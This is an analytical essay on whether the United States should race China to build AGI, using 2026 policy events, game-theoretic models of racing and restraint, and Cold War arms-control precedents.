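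The force's stated purpose suggests a different motive. Trump wrote that it would ensure that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence". Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* reports that Clayton told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high". He has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities. So far, his force's job is to coordinate federal policy. It is neither a conventional regulator nor a research laboratory, though it could later become the centre of a state-led project.

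The Justice Department set up its own task force in the autumn. Bracewell's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) says the task force aims to stop foreign states and criminals from misusing AI and to protect the American lead. The concerns behind these aims resemble the fears of China's spy chief.

The election did not change Trump's position. Afterwards he wrote that he was "100% in favor of Super Intelligence", according to MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress*. But his officials did follow up on the accord, meeting the companies on 3 December and agreeing on deadlines. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies are to have an internal team and an outside auditor by the end of December, and minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. The deadlines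 make it easier to see whether a company has kept its word, but the accord is still voluntary.

### A bill against a rival to the government

The clearest American sign of fear that AI could rival political authority comes from Congress. In September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed to ban superintelligence permanently and to pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the ban would cover any AI able to disempower humanity, "including by overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government", as well as systems that match human performance across a broad range of tasks. It would therefore forbid much of what other people call AGI. Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and the government could dissolve companies that broke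 it.

The sponsors have other motives too. Sanders has campaigned against the power of large companies for decades, and he objects to letting a few technology executives write their own rules. Casar warned of superintelligence "wielded by the wrong humans or by rogue AI", which covers both misuse and loss of control. Neither man would command an American superintelligence, so they would give up little personal power by banning it.

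Their bill had little chance of passing in the Republican Congress and would still face a veto in the new one. Representative Yassamin Ansari still called for Democrats to put a pause and a ban at the top of their agenda on their first day in January, and Casar agreed. More modest bills on safety testing or liability are more likely to pass because some Republicans support them.

### Autocrats and other holders of power

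Vladimir Putin has more personal reason for caution than an American president because he has more potential time in office to lose. He can run again in 2030 and stay until 2036. Katzke and Futerman cite the power that he and Xi have accumulated as a warning of what happens without checks and balances. The same lack of checks makes it less likely that anyone would tell Putin his AGI project was unsafe, or stop him from using an obedient system against his colleagues.

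The table compares officeholders by how long they expect to keep power and how an AGI that obeyed the leader would affect their position.

| Officeholder | Expected time in power | Who can refuse the leader | Effect of an AGI that obeys the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominant autocrat | Until death or removal | Soldiers and officials, at great risk | He needs them less |
| Member of a collective leadership | Often many years | The leader's colleagues | The leader can discard him |
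| US president | Usually eight years at most | Congress, courts, states and companies | He can ignore them more easily |
| Member of Congress | No fixed limit, but regular elections | Congress itself, with the courts and states | The president needs Congress less |

The restraint argument applies to anyone who holds power, but it gives the strongest reason for restraint to people who would not control the AGI. An uncontrollable AGI threatens everyone in the table, and an autocrat may have the most years in office to lose. If the AGI is obedient, it threatens everyone except the person it obeys. In a dictatorship, that person usually decides whether to restrain the project, while in a democracy the others have votes and courts, though they may be too slow or too divided to use them.

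American politics in 2026 fits this pattern, since the president encouraged superintelligence and some members of the opposition tried to ban it. But Democrats have other reasons to distrust Trump and the technology companies, so being out of the White House may not explain their views. If a Democrat wins the presidency in 2028, it will be easier to tell whether the party still wants a ban when its own leader could command the system.

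## Using the estimate to decide whether to race

If Chinese leaders would probably hold back, the United States may not need to race. That depends on what the American government hopes to gain from AGI, how China would respond to an American race, and how long China's restraint would last. Several researchers have modelled these questions, though none set out to study leaders who hold back because they fear for their own power.

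### Why the rival's intentions matter

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) traces the case for racing to four assumptions: AGI is feasible soon, whoever controls it gains a decisive strategic advantage, a state's security depends on who controls it, and somebody else is racing or likely to. The last assumption is about another country's leaders. If it is false, a state has no urgent need to race, even if it accepts the other three.

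An example from Katzke and Futerman shows how much can depend on this claim. The United States is about to build a superintelligence and thinks it has a 90 per cent chance of controlling it, so building carries a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe. It also thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if it does not, and it considers that outcome as bad as catastrophe whether or not China keeps control. A government that cares only about survival will build, because building carries the lower risk. If it put the chance that China would build at 5 per cent, it would hold back, even with the same technology.

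The 20 per cent is an estimate of what China would do if the United States held back. China might behave differently if it saw the United States racing, so the American government also needs an estimate for that case, which this example leaves out.

### How competition affects safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of how a race makes AI more dangerous. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random ability between 0 and a maximum *m*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its ability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

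A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team's AI works, where *e* measures enmity between the teams. When *e* is 0, the teams don't care who wins, and when it is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. In the model, the teams reach a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

How careful the teams are then depends on what they know. If no team knows anyone's ability, even its own, each of the *n* teams chooses *s* = *m*/(*en*), or complete safety if this is more than 1. If every team knows every other team's ability, the most able team wins, and it sets *s* equal to its lead over the runner-up divided by *e*. With enmity at 1 and a lead of 0.3, it chooses a safety level of 0.3 and has a 70 per cent chance of causing a disaster. It does not need to go lower, because the runner-up would have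 to take such large risks to overtake it that winning would not be worth it.

The table applies their formulas to a few cases with *m* = 2, so that the largest possible difference in ability counts for twice as much as giving up all precautions.

| Chance of disaster | No team knows any team's ability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
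| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Enmity between teams makes the race more dangerous, and adding teams usually does too. The exception is when each team knows only its own ability and ability matters a great deal. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. Information also increases the danger, which surprised Armstrong and his co-authors. Teams are always safest when they know nothing about anyone's ability.

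This complicates Sarah Kreps's suggestion, in Perry World House's collection, that a faster and more transparent race might make relations between states steadier. But her concern is that governments will misjudge each other, while the model is about accidents. A government that reveals how close it is to AGI might reassure foreign generals but could still lead engineers in those countries to cut corners on safety.

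The formula for the leader's safety also implies that a rival's restraint can make racing safer for the leader, which can use its larger lead for precautions. Suppose enmity is 1 and the runner-up is 0.1 behind. The leader then has a 90 per cent chance of causing a disaster. If the runner-up drops out and the next team is 0.6 behind, the chance falls to 40 per cent.

However, the runner-up may be in the leader's own country. If one American company is just ahead of another, Chinese restraint does not widen the leading company's lead, so in this model that company takes the same risks as before. As mentioned earlier, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke thought the real race was between American companies. If that is still true, the United States would have to restrain its own companies to get much safety from China's caution.

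A state cannot use the model to decide whether to race, because every team in the model tries to build the AI and chooses only how careful to be.

### When both sides can hold back

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a paper for the American research organisation RAND, models two countries that each choose whether to develop AGI at a baseline pace or accelerate by moving resources away from reducing risk. The country that gets AGI first receives *A*, and the other receives *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to *w*. If either accelerates, both lose *d*, which represents the danger that accelerating creates for everyone.

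The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if

(0.5 − *w*)(*A* − *B*) > *d*.

The left side is what a country gains by accelerating while the other stays careful, not counting the added danger. When this gain exceeds the added danger, each country does better by accelerating, no matter what the other does, even though both would be better off if neither accelerated.

Suppose that *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *w* is 0.25, so the left side is 20. If *d* is 10, a country facing a careful rival gets 70 by accelerating and 60 by staying careful, so it accelerates. The rival reasons in the same way, and each ends up with 50. If *d* is 30, accelerating alone brings only 50, while staying careful still brings 60, so a country that trusts its rival to stay careful will stay careful too. But if the rival accelerates, accelerating too brings 30 and staying careful brings 10. This is a coordination game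 with two stable outcomes, in which both countries stay careful or both accelerate, and each country's choice depends on what it expects of the other. A country should stay careful if it is at least two-thirds sure that its rival will.

So the estimate of whether a rival's leaders would restrain their AGI project matters only in the coordination game. In the prisoner's dilemma, a country accelerates even if it is certain that the rival won't.

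In both games, a country accelerates if its rival does. This is partly because Abraham and her colleagues assume that one country's haste creates all the danger and the other's adds none. They list this assumption among the model's limitations. If the second country's haste added more than 20 to the shared cost in the example above, a country would do better to stay careful even if its rival raced.

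They also consider a longer game, in which AGI may or may not arrive in each period and the countries earn ordinary returns from AI while they wait. In the first example, accelerating alone brings a net gain of 10. If AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in each period, staying careful is stable if its ordinary returns are at least 1.1 higher than a lone accelerator's. If the chance is 50 per cent, they must be at least 10 higher. Restraint is therefore harder to sustain as AGI gets closer. Each country can threaten to accelerate for good if the other does, but the threat works only if the country making it can detect cheating.

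Abraham and colleagues assume that AGI will arrive and that both countries judge its benefits and dangers the same way. If the restraint argument is right, the second assumption is wrong, because some leaders have more to fear from AGI than others. A country could also refuse AGI altogether, whereas even the careful countries in their model are trying to build it.

*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a 2026 LessWrong post by a philosophy teacher, models a race that both sides can stop. If nobody builds superintelligence, nothing changes. If one side builds it, that side either gains something worth *W* or causes a disaster with a loss of *D*. Building alone is better than a mutual pause only if the chance of disaster is below *W*/(*W* + *D*). This threshold is 50 per cent if *D* equals *W*, 10 per cent if *D* is nine times *W*, and 1 per cent if *D* is 99 times *W*.

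This formula leaves out the harm from losing the race because it compares building alone with nobody building. People who argue for racing often stress how terrible it would be to lose to China. That is a reason for the United States to build, but only if China will build.

Leaders may not weigh *W* and *D* as their citizens would. One commenter pointed out that a superintelligence built quickly could let an individual decision-maker live more or less forever instead of dying of old age. A leader who believed this might accept a much higher chance of disaster.

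### Do the reasons for racing defeat it?

Katzke and Futerman argue that anyone who accepts the usual reasons for racing should oppose a race. Those reasons depend on two assumptions, that AGI would bring the decisive military advantage discussed earlier and that states understand this and put their survival first. If both hold, China would see an American project as a threat to its existence and might attack American data centres before the project was finished, using cyberattacks or conventional weapons in the hope of keeping the war limited. An advantage that large would also require AI to improve extremely fast, which is when its developers would find it hardest to control.

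Spying makes the problem worse. If China can steal the American work, the United States gains little by racing, and if it can't, China has more reason to attack. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to avoid a serious risk of war. China might not have noticed how important superintelligence is, but then the United States would have no reason to race against it. The United States might hide its progress, but its data centres would probably be too large to conceal. Or China might expect to win, but then the race would be so close that nobody would have time for safety.

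This matters even if China does not build AGI. Chinese leaders who refuse to build it because they think nobody can control it should also fear an American one, and they might try to sabotage it. In another RAND model, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), the United States and China sabotage each other when the game is played only once, although cooperation would bring them the most economic growth.

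Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma, which has the same structure as the coordination game above. In their illustrative payoffs, a state gets 10 if both sides cooperate, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if only the rival races. With these payoffs, a state should cooperate if it thinks there is more than about an 11 per cent chance that its rival will. They infer that even quite imperfect verification would be enough. But the threshold is so low because they value racing alone at only 2, a figure that a supporter of racing would reject.

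Their argument also depends on leaders understanding the danger. It would not reassure a state if its rival's leaders believed their own engineers could easily keep a superintelligence obedient, and earlier sections gave several reasons why leaders might believe this.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start with payoffs closer to the view they oppose, in which the race is a prisoner's dilemma. A state gets 4 if it races alone, 3 if both sides hold back, 2 if both race and 0 if only its rival races. They then lower the payoff when both race to 1, because haste increases several independent risks, including nuclear war and misuse, and leaves less time for safety research. They lower the payoff for racing alone to 3, because a lead in AI may not bring a decisive advantage. Finally, they raise the payoff when both hold back to 5, because cooperation would bring further benefits.

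Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum ask readers to focus on the order of the payoffs, not their exact size, but the order alone shows where their argument needs support. After the second change, racing alone and mutual restraint are worth the same. Holding back is then as good as racing if the rival is certain to hold back, and worse otherwise. Doubts about the danger and the prize are therefore not enough to support the argument, which also needs either the gains from cooperation or a further claim that they make in the text but leave out of their tables.

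According to this claim, a state that races makes its rival more likely to race. The rival may conclude that it must race to protect itself, or that mutual restraint has become impossible. Racing could then bring about the threat that was supposed to justify it. Those who make this claim do not say whether a state should race if it were certain that its rival would race regardless, because they think no government can be certain of this.

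### An illustration with provocation

The following example adds provocation to the calculation. Its payoffs are invented for illustration, and higher numbers are better for the home state.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Home state holds back | 80 | 20 |
| Home state races | 65 | 40 |

Let *r* be the chance that the rival holds back unless provoked. Let *p* be the provocation probability, the chance that the home state's racing makes a rival race that would otherwise have held back. If the home state holds back, it gets 80 with probability *r* and 20 otherwise, so it can expect

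20 + 60*r*.

If it races, it has the field to itself only when the rival was going to hold back and is not provoked, which has a probability of *r*(1 − *p*). It can then expect

40 + 25*r*(1 − *p*).

Holding back is better once *r* reaches 20/(35 + 25*p*). That threshold is 57 per cent if racing would not provoke the rival (*p* = 0) and falls to 33 per cent if racing is certain to provoke it (*p* = 1). It falls because a home state that provokes its rival gives up a peaceful outcome for a two-sided race.

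An analyst in an earlier example thought there was a 20 per cent chance that China's leaders would restrain their project, and raised this to 23 per cent after a call for human control. With these payoffs, the United States should race at either figure, whatever the value of *p*. The same analyst would have gone from 20 to 71 per cent if a Chinese minister had told officials that some systems were too dangerous for China to build. At 71 per cent, the United States should hold back, whatever the value of *p*. Weak evidence of restraint may therefore justify a small change in the estimate without changing the decision.

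The value of *p* depends on why a state holds back. In the earlier model of a ruler's choice, some leaders would build AGI once a foreign one seemed likely enough, so they are easy to provoke. A few feared their own AGI more than anyone else's, and for them *p* is zero. If a state holds back only because it lacks chips, *p* is low for now because the state cannot speed up much, however alarmed it is. But *r* will fall when it gets the chips.

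### When restraint invites a race

Suppose the home state would get 90 from racing alone, instead of 65, and everything else stays the same. Racing is now worth 40 + 50*r*(1 − *p*), and holding back is better once *r* reaches 20/(10 + 50*p*). If *p* is below 0.2, that threshold is above 100 per cent, so the home state should race no matter how sure it is that the rival will hold back.

| Provocation probability (*p*) | Hold back if *r* is at least (racing alone worth 65) | Hold back if *r* is at least (racing alone worth 90) |
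|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57% | never |
| 0.2 | 50% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 42% | 57% |
| 1 | 33% | 33% |

The two columns agree when racing is certain to provoke the rival, because the home state never gets to race alone.

The case where *p* = 0 shows why reassurance fails. Compared with holding back, racing gains the home state 20 in protection if the rival races (40 instead of 20) and 10 in dominance if it does not (90 instead of 80). As *r* rises, protection accounts for less of the expected gain from racing and dominance for more. If *r* is 20 per cent, racing is worth 50 and holding back 32. If *r* is 90 per cent, racing is worth 85 and holding back 74. The government races in both cases, but in the second it cannot honestly say that it is racing because its rival is.

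The strongest version of the restraint argument is therefore risky to rely on. If China's leaders would refuse AGI whatever the United States did, *r* would be 100 per cent and *p* would be zero. That would remove any need to race for safety, but it would also give a government that wanted dominance its best opportunity to achieve it.

Whether a state wants dominance depends partly on how safe it thinks AGI is. Suppose that an AGI under the home state's control is worth 100 to it, mutual restraint is worth 80, and a disaster is worth 0. Racing alone is then worth 65 if the chance of disaster is 35 per cent, and 90 if the chance is 10 per cent. It is worth the same as mutual restraint if the chance is 20 per cent. The formula in *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* gives the same figure (*W* = 20 and *D* = 80). A rival's restraint can lower the chance of disaster, since a leader with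 more time can take more precautions. The rival's restraint could therefore raise the value of racing alone from 65 to 90, as well as making it more likely that the home state would be alone.

Katzke and Futerman assume that states race to survive and do not seek dominance for its own sake. A purely defensive state probably would not prefer racing alone to mutual restraint. But they also quote Amodei's hope that the strategy described earlier could bring an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the United States' position after the Soviet Union collapsed. Someone who shares that hope values racing alone much more than safety would require.

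A state might also race for dominance because it expects its rival's restraint to end. If it thinks China's current leaders will hold back but their successors won't, it may want to secure a permanent advantage before the leadership changes. It would then be using China's restraint to get ahead, and if China noticed this, it would have good reason to stop holding back.

### Testing the illustration

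The payoffs are open to dispute, and reasonable changes to them can reverse the decision. The political scientist James Fearon, in Perry World House's collection, doubts that AGI would end nuclear powers' vulnerability to one another. He argues that even a state with AGI could not be confident of destroying all of an enemy's weapons, because it could not rehearse the attack and the enemy could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably or keep its systems off networks. If he is right, a state with nuclear weapons has less to fear from a rival that gets AGI first.

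Suppose this raises the home state's payoff when only the rival races from 20 to 40. If the payoff for racing alone is back at 65, holding back is better for any *r* above zero. Someone who expects the winner to dictate terms to everyone else might instead lower the payoff when only the rival races to 0. Holding back would then require *r* to be at least 73 per cent if nothing would provoke the rival, and at least 50 per cent if racing were certain to provoke it. People with these two views could agree completely about China's leaders and still disagree about whether to race.

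Even if Fearon is right about the weapons, that may not change what governments do. In the same collection, Karl Mueller stresses that stability depends on what leaders believe about AGI, whether or not they are correct. An American president who thinks AGI will make China's missiles useless will put a high value on being the only one to race, and a Chinese leader who thinks the same may attack to prevent it.

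A single value of *r* also does not show how the rival may change. Suppose that *r* is 70 per cent today, but each year there is a 10 per cent chance that the rival's restraint ends because a new leader takes over or AGI becomes cheaper. After two years, *r* is just under 57 per cent, and the home state should race if nothing would provoke the rival. After five years, *r* is about 41 per cent. The home state therefore needs to keep updating its estimate of *r*, but it does not need to decide today for all five years.

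Holding back is safer if the home state can still respond after the rival starts. If it could detect the rival's project and partly catch up, its payoff when the rival moves first might be 35 instead of 20. The value of *r* at which it should hold back would then fall from 57 to 25 per cent, even with no risk of provocation. The home state may therefore gain more from better intelligence on foreign data centres than from a more exact estimate of what foreign leaders want. A very fast intelligence explosion would remove most of this benefit, because the home state would have no time to catch up.

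A rival that does not build AGI may still steal or copy one, which makes racing for dominance less attractive. In 2025, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum placed AI companies at level 2 or 3 on a five-level security scale, where level 5 means being able to withstand the most determined operations by well-resourced states. They doubted that the companies could prevent such states from stealing their models. A competitor can also close part of the gap without breaking in, by training its own model on the leading model's answers to ordinary users.

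Suppose racing alone is worth 90 to the home state if no theft occurs, but a theft would leave it as badly off as a two-sided race, which is worth 40. If the chance of theft is 20 per cent, racing alone is worth 80 on average (0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 40), the same as mutual restraint. At any higher chance, a state that is certain its rival will hold back should hold back too.

How likely a restrained rival is to steal the model depends on why it is restrained. Leaders who think that nobody can control AGI have little use for a stolen copy, though an ambitious general might want one. Leaders who hold back to save money may plan to let others pay for the research. Abraham and colleagues point out that the country that comes second can benefit from the first one's efforts. Leaders who hold back because they are short of chips would want the model, but might lack the computing power to make much use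 of it.

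## How beliefs about a rival's leaders change the race, and what agreements can build on

A government that acts on its beliefs about a rival's leaders may change what those leaders do. International relations scholars call the underlying problem the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe and prompt them to respond. If a government wrongly believes that a rival is racing to AGI, its response could lead the rival to start racing.

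Suppose the United States and China are in the coordination game from the last section, where each should stay careful if it is at least two-thirds sure that the other will. Both start out 75 per cent sure, so neither accelerates. Then a mistaken intelligence report lowers American confidence to 60 per cent. The United States accelerates, and China notices and accelerates in response, which American officials mistake for evidence that the report was right.

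If the United States races first, it loses its best chance of finding out whether China would have raced anyway. American leaders who then see China race will learn much less from it than they think. Suppose their analysts had seen a 40 per cent chance that China would race whatever the United States did, and a 60 per cent chance that it would race only in response, with a 90 per cent chance of responding to an American race. Seeing China race should then raise the first figure only from 40 to about 43 per cent (0.40 / 0.94), because either kind of government would probably race once the United States had.

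The belief that a rival's leaders won't show restraint can also weaken the people in that country who argue for it. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes a meeting in Shanghai in the summer of 2025, just as the White House released an AI plan that opens by declaring that the United States is racing for global dominance. A Chinese participant said this made things very hard for those in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. One remark at a conference is weak evidence, but an official in Beijing who recommends caution has to explain why China should hold back while the Americans say they intend to dominate.

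### How Washington came to believe in a race

American fears of losing an AI race to China date from China's AI plan of 2017. As early as that year, Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in government money to keep up, according to a New Yorker report cited by Transformer. One official later concluded this was a sales pitch. In 2021 a national commission chaired by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, called for much more military spending on AI and tighter controls on chip-making equipment. The Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips in October 2022. After ChatGPT appeared the following month, some administration officials became convinced that AGI might arrive soon and suddenly, and that whoever built it first would dominate permanently.

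Leopold Aschenbrenner combined these ideas in his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He predicted that the Chinese Communist Party would recognise the importance of AGI, and wanted a trillion-dollar programme of data centres and power stations to keep the United States ahead. He argued that a healthy lead would let the country spend some of its time on safety at the critical moment. Five months later, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program". In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, took out a full-page advertisement in the Washington Post telling the new president that America had to win "the AI War".

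People have used the AI race to argue for opposite policies. Biden's officials cited it to justify cutting off chips, while David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, cited it to argue for selling them so that the world would run on American technology. Companies have also cited it to oppose a Californian safety bill and to support looser copyright rules.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh concludes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". The history above supports him on who promoted the story, but the story could still be true even if its promoters benefit from it. Whether China is racing depends on what China does, and the Transformer article's evidence is mostly of the kind already covered. The article adds that China's new Five-Year Plan promises only to "explore development paths" for general AI, and that the state planning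 agency compares AI to steam engines and electricity. It predates Zhipu's plan for self-improving systems. Its author wrote the underlying paper with Ó hÉigeartaigh, so the two sources are not independent.

The best reply to Ó hÉigeartaigh is that China's caution could be a cover. A government with a secret AGI project would also write about steam engines in public and call for human control abroad. Outsiders cannot rule this out by reading documents, but they can look for the side effects of secrecy. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgii Flerov guessed that the Americans were working on a bomb because their articles on nuclear fission had stopped appearing in journals. Leading Chinese laboratories still publish their methods and release models for anyone to download. A separate secret project is still possible, but it would need chips and electricity on a scale that is hard to hide. Someone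 who counts both loud ambition and silence as signs of a race is not testing the belief that there is one.

### What would happen after an American win

In *'Winning' AI Arms Races*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern asks supporters of a race to consider what happens after victory, which they usually don't discuss. In Gwern's scenario, the United States gets AGI a year or two before China, which is quite likely if only one side is racing. Every other government then knows that AGI is possible and has a good idea of how to build it. Xi realises how badly he has misjudged the situation, declares a national emergency and starts a crash programme.

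The United States would have perhaps a year to do something lasting about this. Gwern's options include hacking Chinese laboratories on a massive scale, lobbying the United Nations to ban rival AGIs and approve air strikes, buying China off with a share of the technology, or just enjoying rapid growth until the Chinese systems arrive. He suspects that a real government would avoid the drastic options and settle for something easier, in which case the race would have achieved very little.

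The years after 1945 support Gwern's view. The United States had the only atomic bombs for four years and did not use them to stop the Soviet project, although the mathematician John von Neumann favoured an early attack. Stalin's response to Hiroshima also closely resembled the one Gwern expects from Xi.

Gwern's argument is weaker if a short lead in time becomes an enormous lead in ability. Suppose AI systems double in capability every four months. A country that is a year ahead then has systems eight times as capable as its rival's. If AGI speeds up research until the doubling time is one month, a year's lead makes them 4,096 times as capable. A government with that kind of lead might be able to disable a rival's project without bombing anyone. Gwern thinks it is unserious to plan on asking the AGIs for an idea, because their workable ideas might be ones the government had already refused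 to carry out. That warning is fair for an eightfold lead, but it is hard to be confident that it applies to a 4,096-fold lead.

He also assumes that Xi would want an AGI after seeing one. An American success would increase the threat to Xi and show him that the technology works, as Hiroshima did for Stalin. But an American AGI that visibly escaped control might frighten Xi into stopping.

A race to superintelligence would be dangerous whoever won it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that China does not yet appear determined to race, but may feel compelled to if the idea of a race takes hold. The United States might then lose the race, get into a war that could turn nuclear, or lose control of the technology along with everyone else. Rendall and his co-authors are less sure than Katzke and Futerman that China would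 attack American data centres, because leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until someone has built it, and would hesitate to attack a nuclear-armed state over research that looks harmless. They expect this reluctance to weaken if one side's AI were clearly undergoing an intelligence explosion.

Their judgement that China is not racing adds little new evidence, because it relies partly on Ó hÉigeartaigh and on ChinaTalk's debate of April 2025. Two of the three also wrote *Against racing to AGI*. Their claim that China could be pushed into a race has better recent support, because Chinese officials reacted to Mythos by urging their own companies to match it.

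### Two Cold War mistakes

After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in October 1957, American intelligence estimated that the Soviets could have 500 intercontinental missiles within a few years. Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the fear by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on the "missile gap" in 1960. By September 1961, analysts using satellite photographs had cut their estimate of Soviet strength to between 10 and 25 launchers. The true number was probably lower, perhaps as few as four.

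The United States nevertheless deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Khrushchev sent shorter-range missiles to Cuba in 1962, partly to make up for a weakness that American officials had by then made public. Around 1970 the Soviet Union overtook the United States in the number of intercontinental missiles, so the race that Americans had largely imagined in 1960 had become real. The Soviet Union had reasons for this build-up besides the American deployment, including its humiliation over Cuba.

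Western governments made the opposite mistake with biological weapons. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, and the treaty took effect in 1975 without routine inspections. Meanwhile, the Soviet government built Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes that employed tens of thousands of people and worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox. When anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 66 people, officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States suspected a violation, but outsiders learned the size of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of the institutes, defected to Britain in 1989.

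Soviet officials also misread the Americans. Richard Nixon had renounced biological weapons in 1969, before any treaty required it, and the United States destroyed its stocks. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, later said that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating, and that he changed his mind only when he toured American sites in 1991. He told this story after moving to the United States, so it calls for some caution. If it is true, American restraint failed to reassure Soviet officials because they could not see it for themselves.

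Satellites can photograph missile silos, but a biological weapons laboratory looks much like a vaccine plant. An AGI project shares features with both. Its data centres are large and use a lot of power, but nobody can tell from outside what the chips are computing, and a crucial advance in training methods might fit on a single page. A government that counted only data centres could avoid overestimating its rival, the mistake behind the missile gap, and still miss secret work like the Soviet biological weapons programme Biopreparat.

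### Whether shared fear can support an agreement

If leaders refused AGI to protect their own power, they would have a selfish reason to keep an agreement that bans it. That reason holds if rival leaders both fear an AI that nobody can control, since each then wants the other to stop and gives up little by stopping too. But if each mainly fears an obedient AGI in the other's hands, each would feel safest if he alone had it. Both would call for AI to stay under human control, but each would mean control by his own side.

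Rivals often find it easier to cooperate against third parties. In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated the Non-Proliferation Treaty to keep nuclear weapons away from other countries, while continuing to build their own. The United States and China could likewise agree to keep dangerous models from terrorists, and perhaps to supervise their own companies more closely, without slowing a state-led project.

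Inspection helps most with leaders who are wavering. The ruler in the first worked example builds AGI if he sees more than a 50 per cent chance that his rival will. If an agreement with inspections lowers his estimate from 60 to 30 per cent, he decides not to build, and keeps the agreement out of self-interest. Another ruler in the same example greatly fears a foreign AGI and trusts his own engineers, so he builds at anything above 7 per cent, and no realistic inspection could bring his estimate that low.

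An agreement based on two leaders' fears may also end when one of them leaves. Trump, who has two years left in office, told Xi in November that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

### The talks of 2026

Trump's summit in Beijing in May had few concrete results, the Los Angeles Times reports. The Wall Street Journal had reported that spring that the two governments were considering official talks on AI, with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leading for the United States. Bessent met his Chinese counterpart in New York in September, mainly to discuss AI, and proposed that each country notify the other of problems. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, calls this the countries' first AI dialogue, but Biden's officials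 had already held AI talks with China in Geneva in May 2024.

Xi came to Washington a few days later. Afterwards both governments announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares their statements, which match almost word for word, except that the White House writes "Super Intelligence" where the Chinese State Council writes "AI". The White House also said that the two leaders had agreed on the new term. Trump played down the rest, telling reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that, since it led by at least a year, he was "not looking to open it up" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). Aschenbrenner had hoped that a lead would allow time for safety, but Trump treated it as a reason to share less.

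On 10 November Bessent described a more ambitious agenda, saying he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). A week later, nobody had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

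Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Trump, who had rejected guardrails in September, told reporters that superintelligence "may be too super" and that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails". He did not say what they would be or when anyone would negotiate them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). In China's account, published in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for closer coordination against AI's safety risks and for AI to remain under human control.

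Bessent went further the same day, telling CNBC that both presidents wanted a human involved in any major military operation. That is a broader promise than the one Biden and Xi made about nuclear weapons in 2024. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no such agreement in any written statement from the talks. According to Centrum.cz's Czech report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, the Chinese foreign ministry mentioned human control but no specific limits on military systems.

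| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue (September) | "Super Intelligence" talks, to resume by November | "AI" talks, to resume in November |
| Incident channel (September) | Agreed | Agreed |
| General limits (November) | "Joint guardrails", no details | Coordination on safety risks, human control |
| Military AI (November) | A human involved in every major operation | No specific limit |

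The two governments probably negotiated the September wording together. In November the Americans claimed more than the Chinese confirmed. Trump's party had just lost the midterm elections, so he had good reason to announce a result. China may also have agreed to things that it left out of its summary. In either case, when only one side describes a commitment, the other side has made no public promise that it could break.

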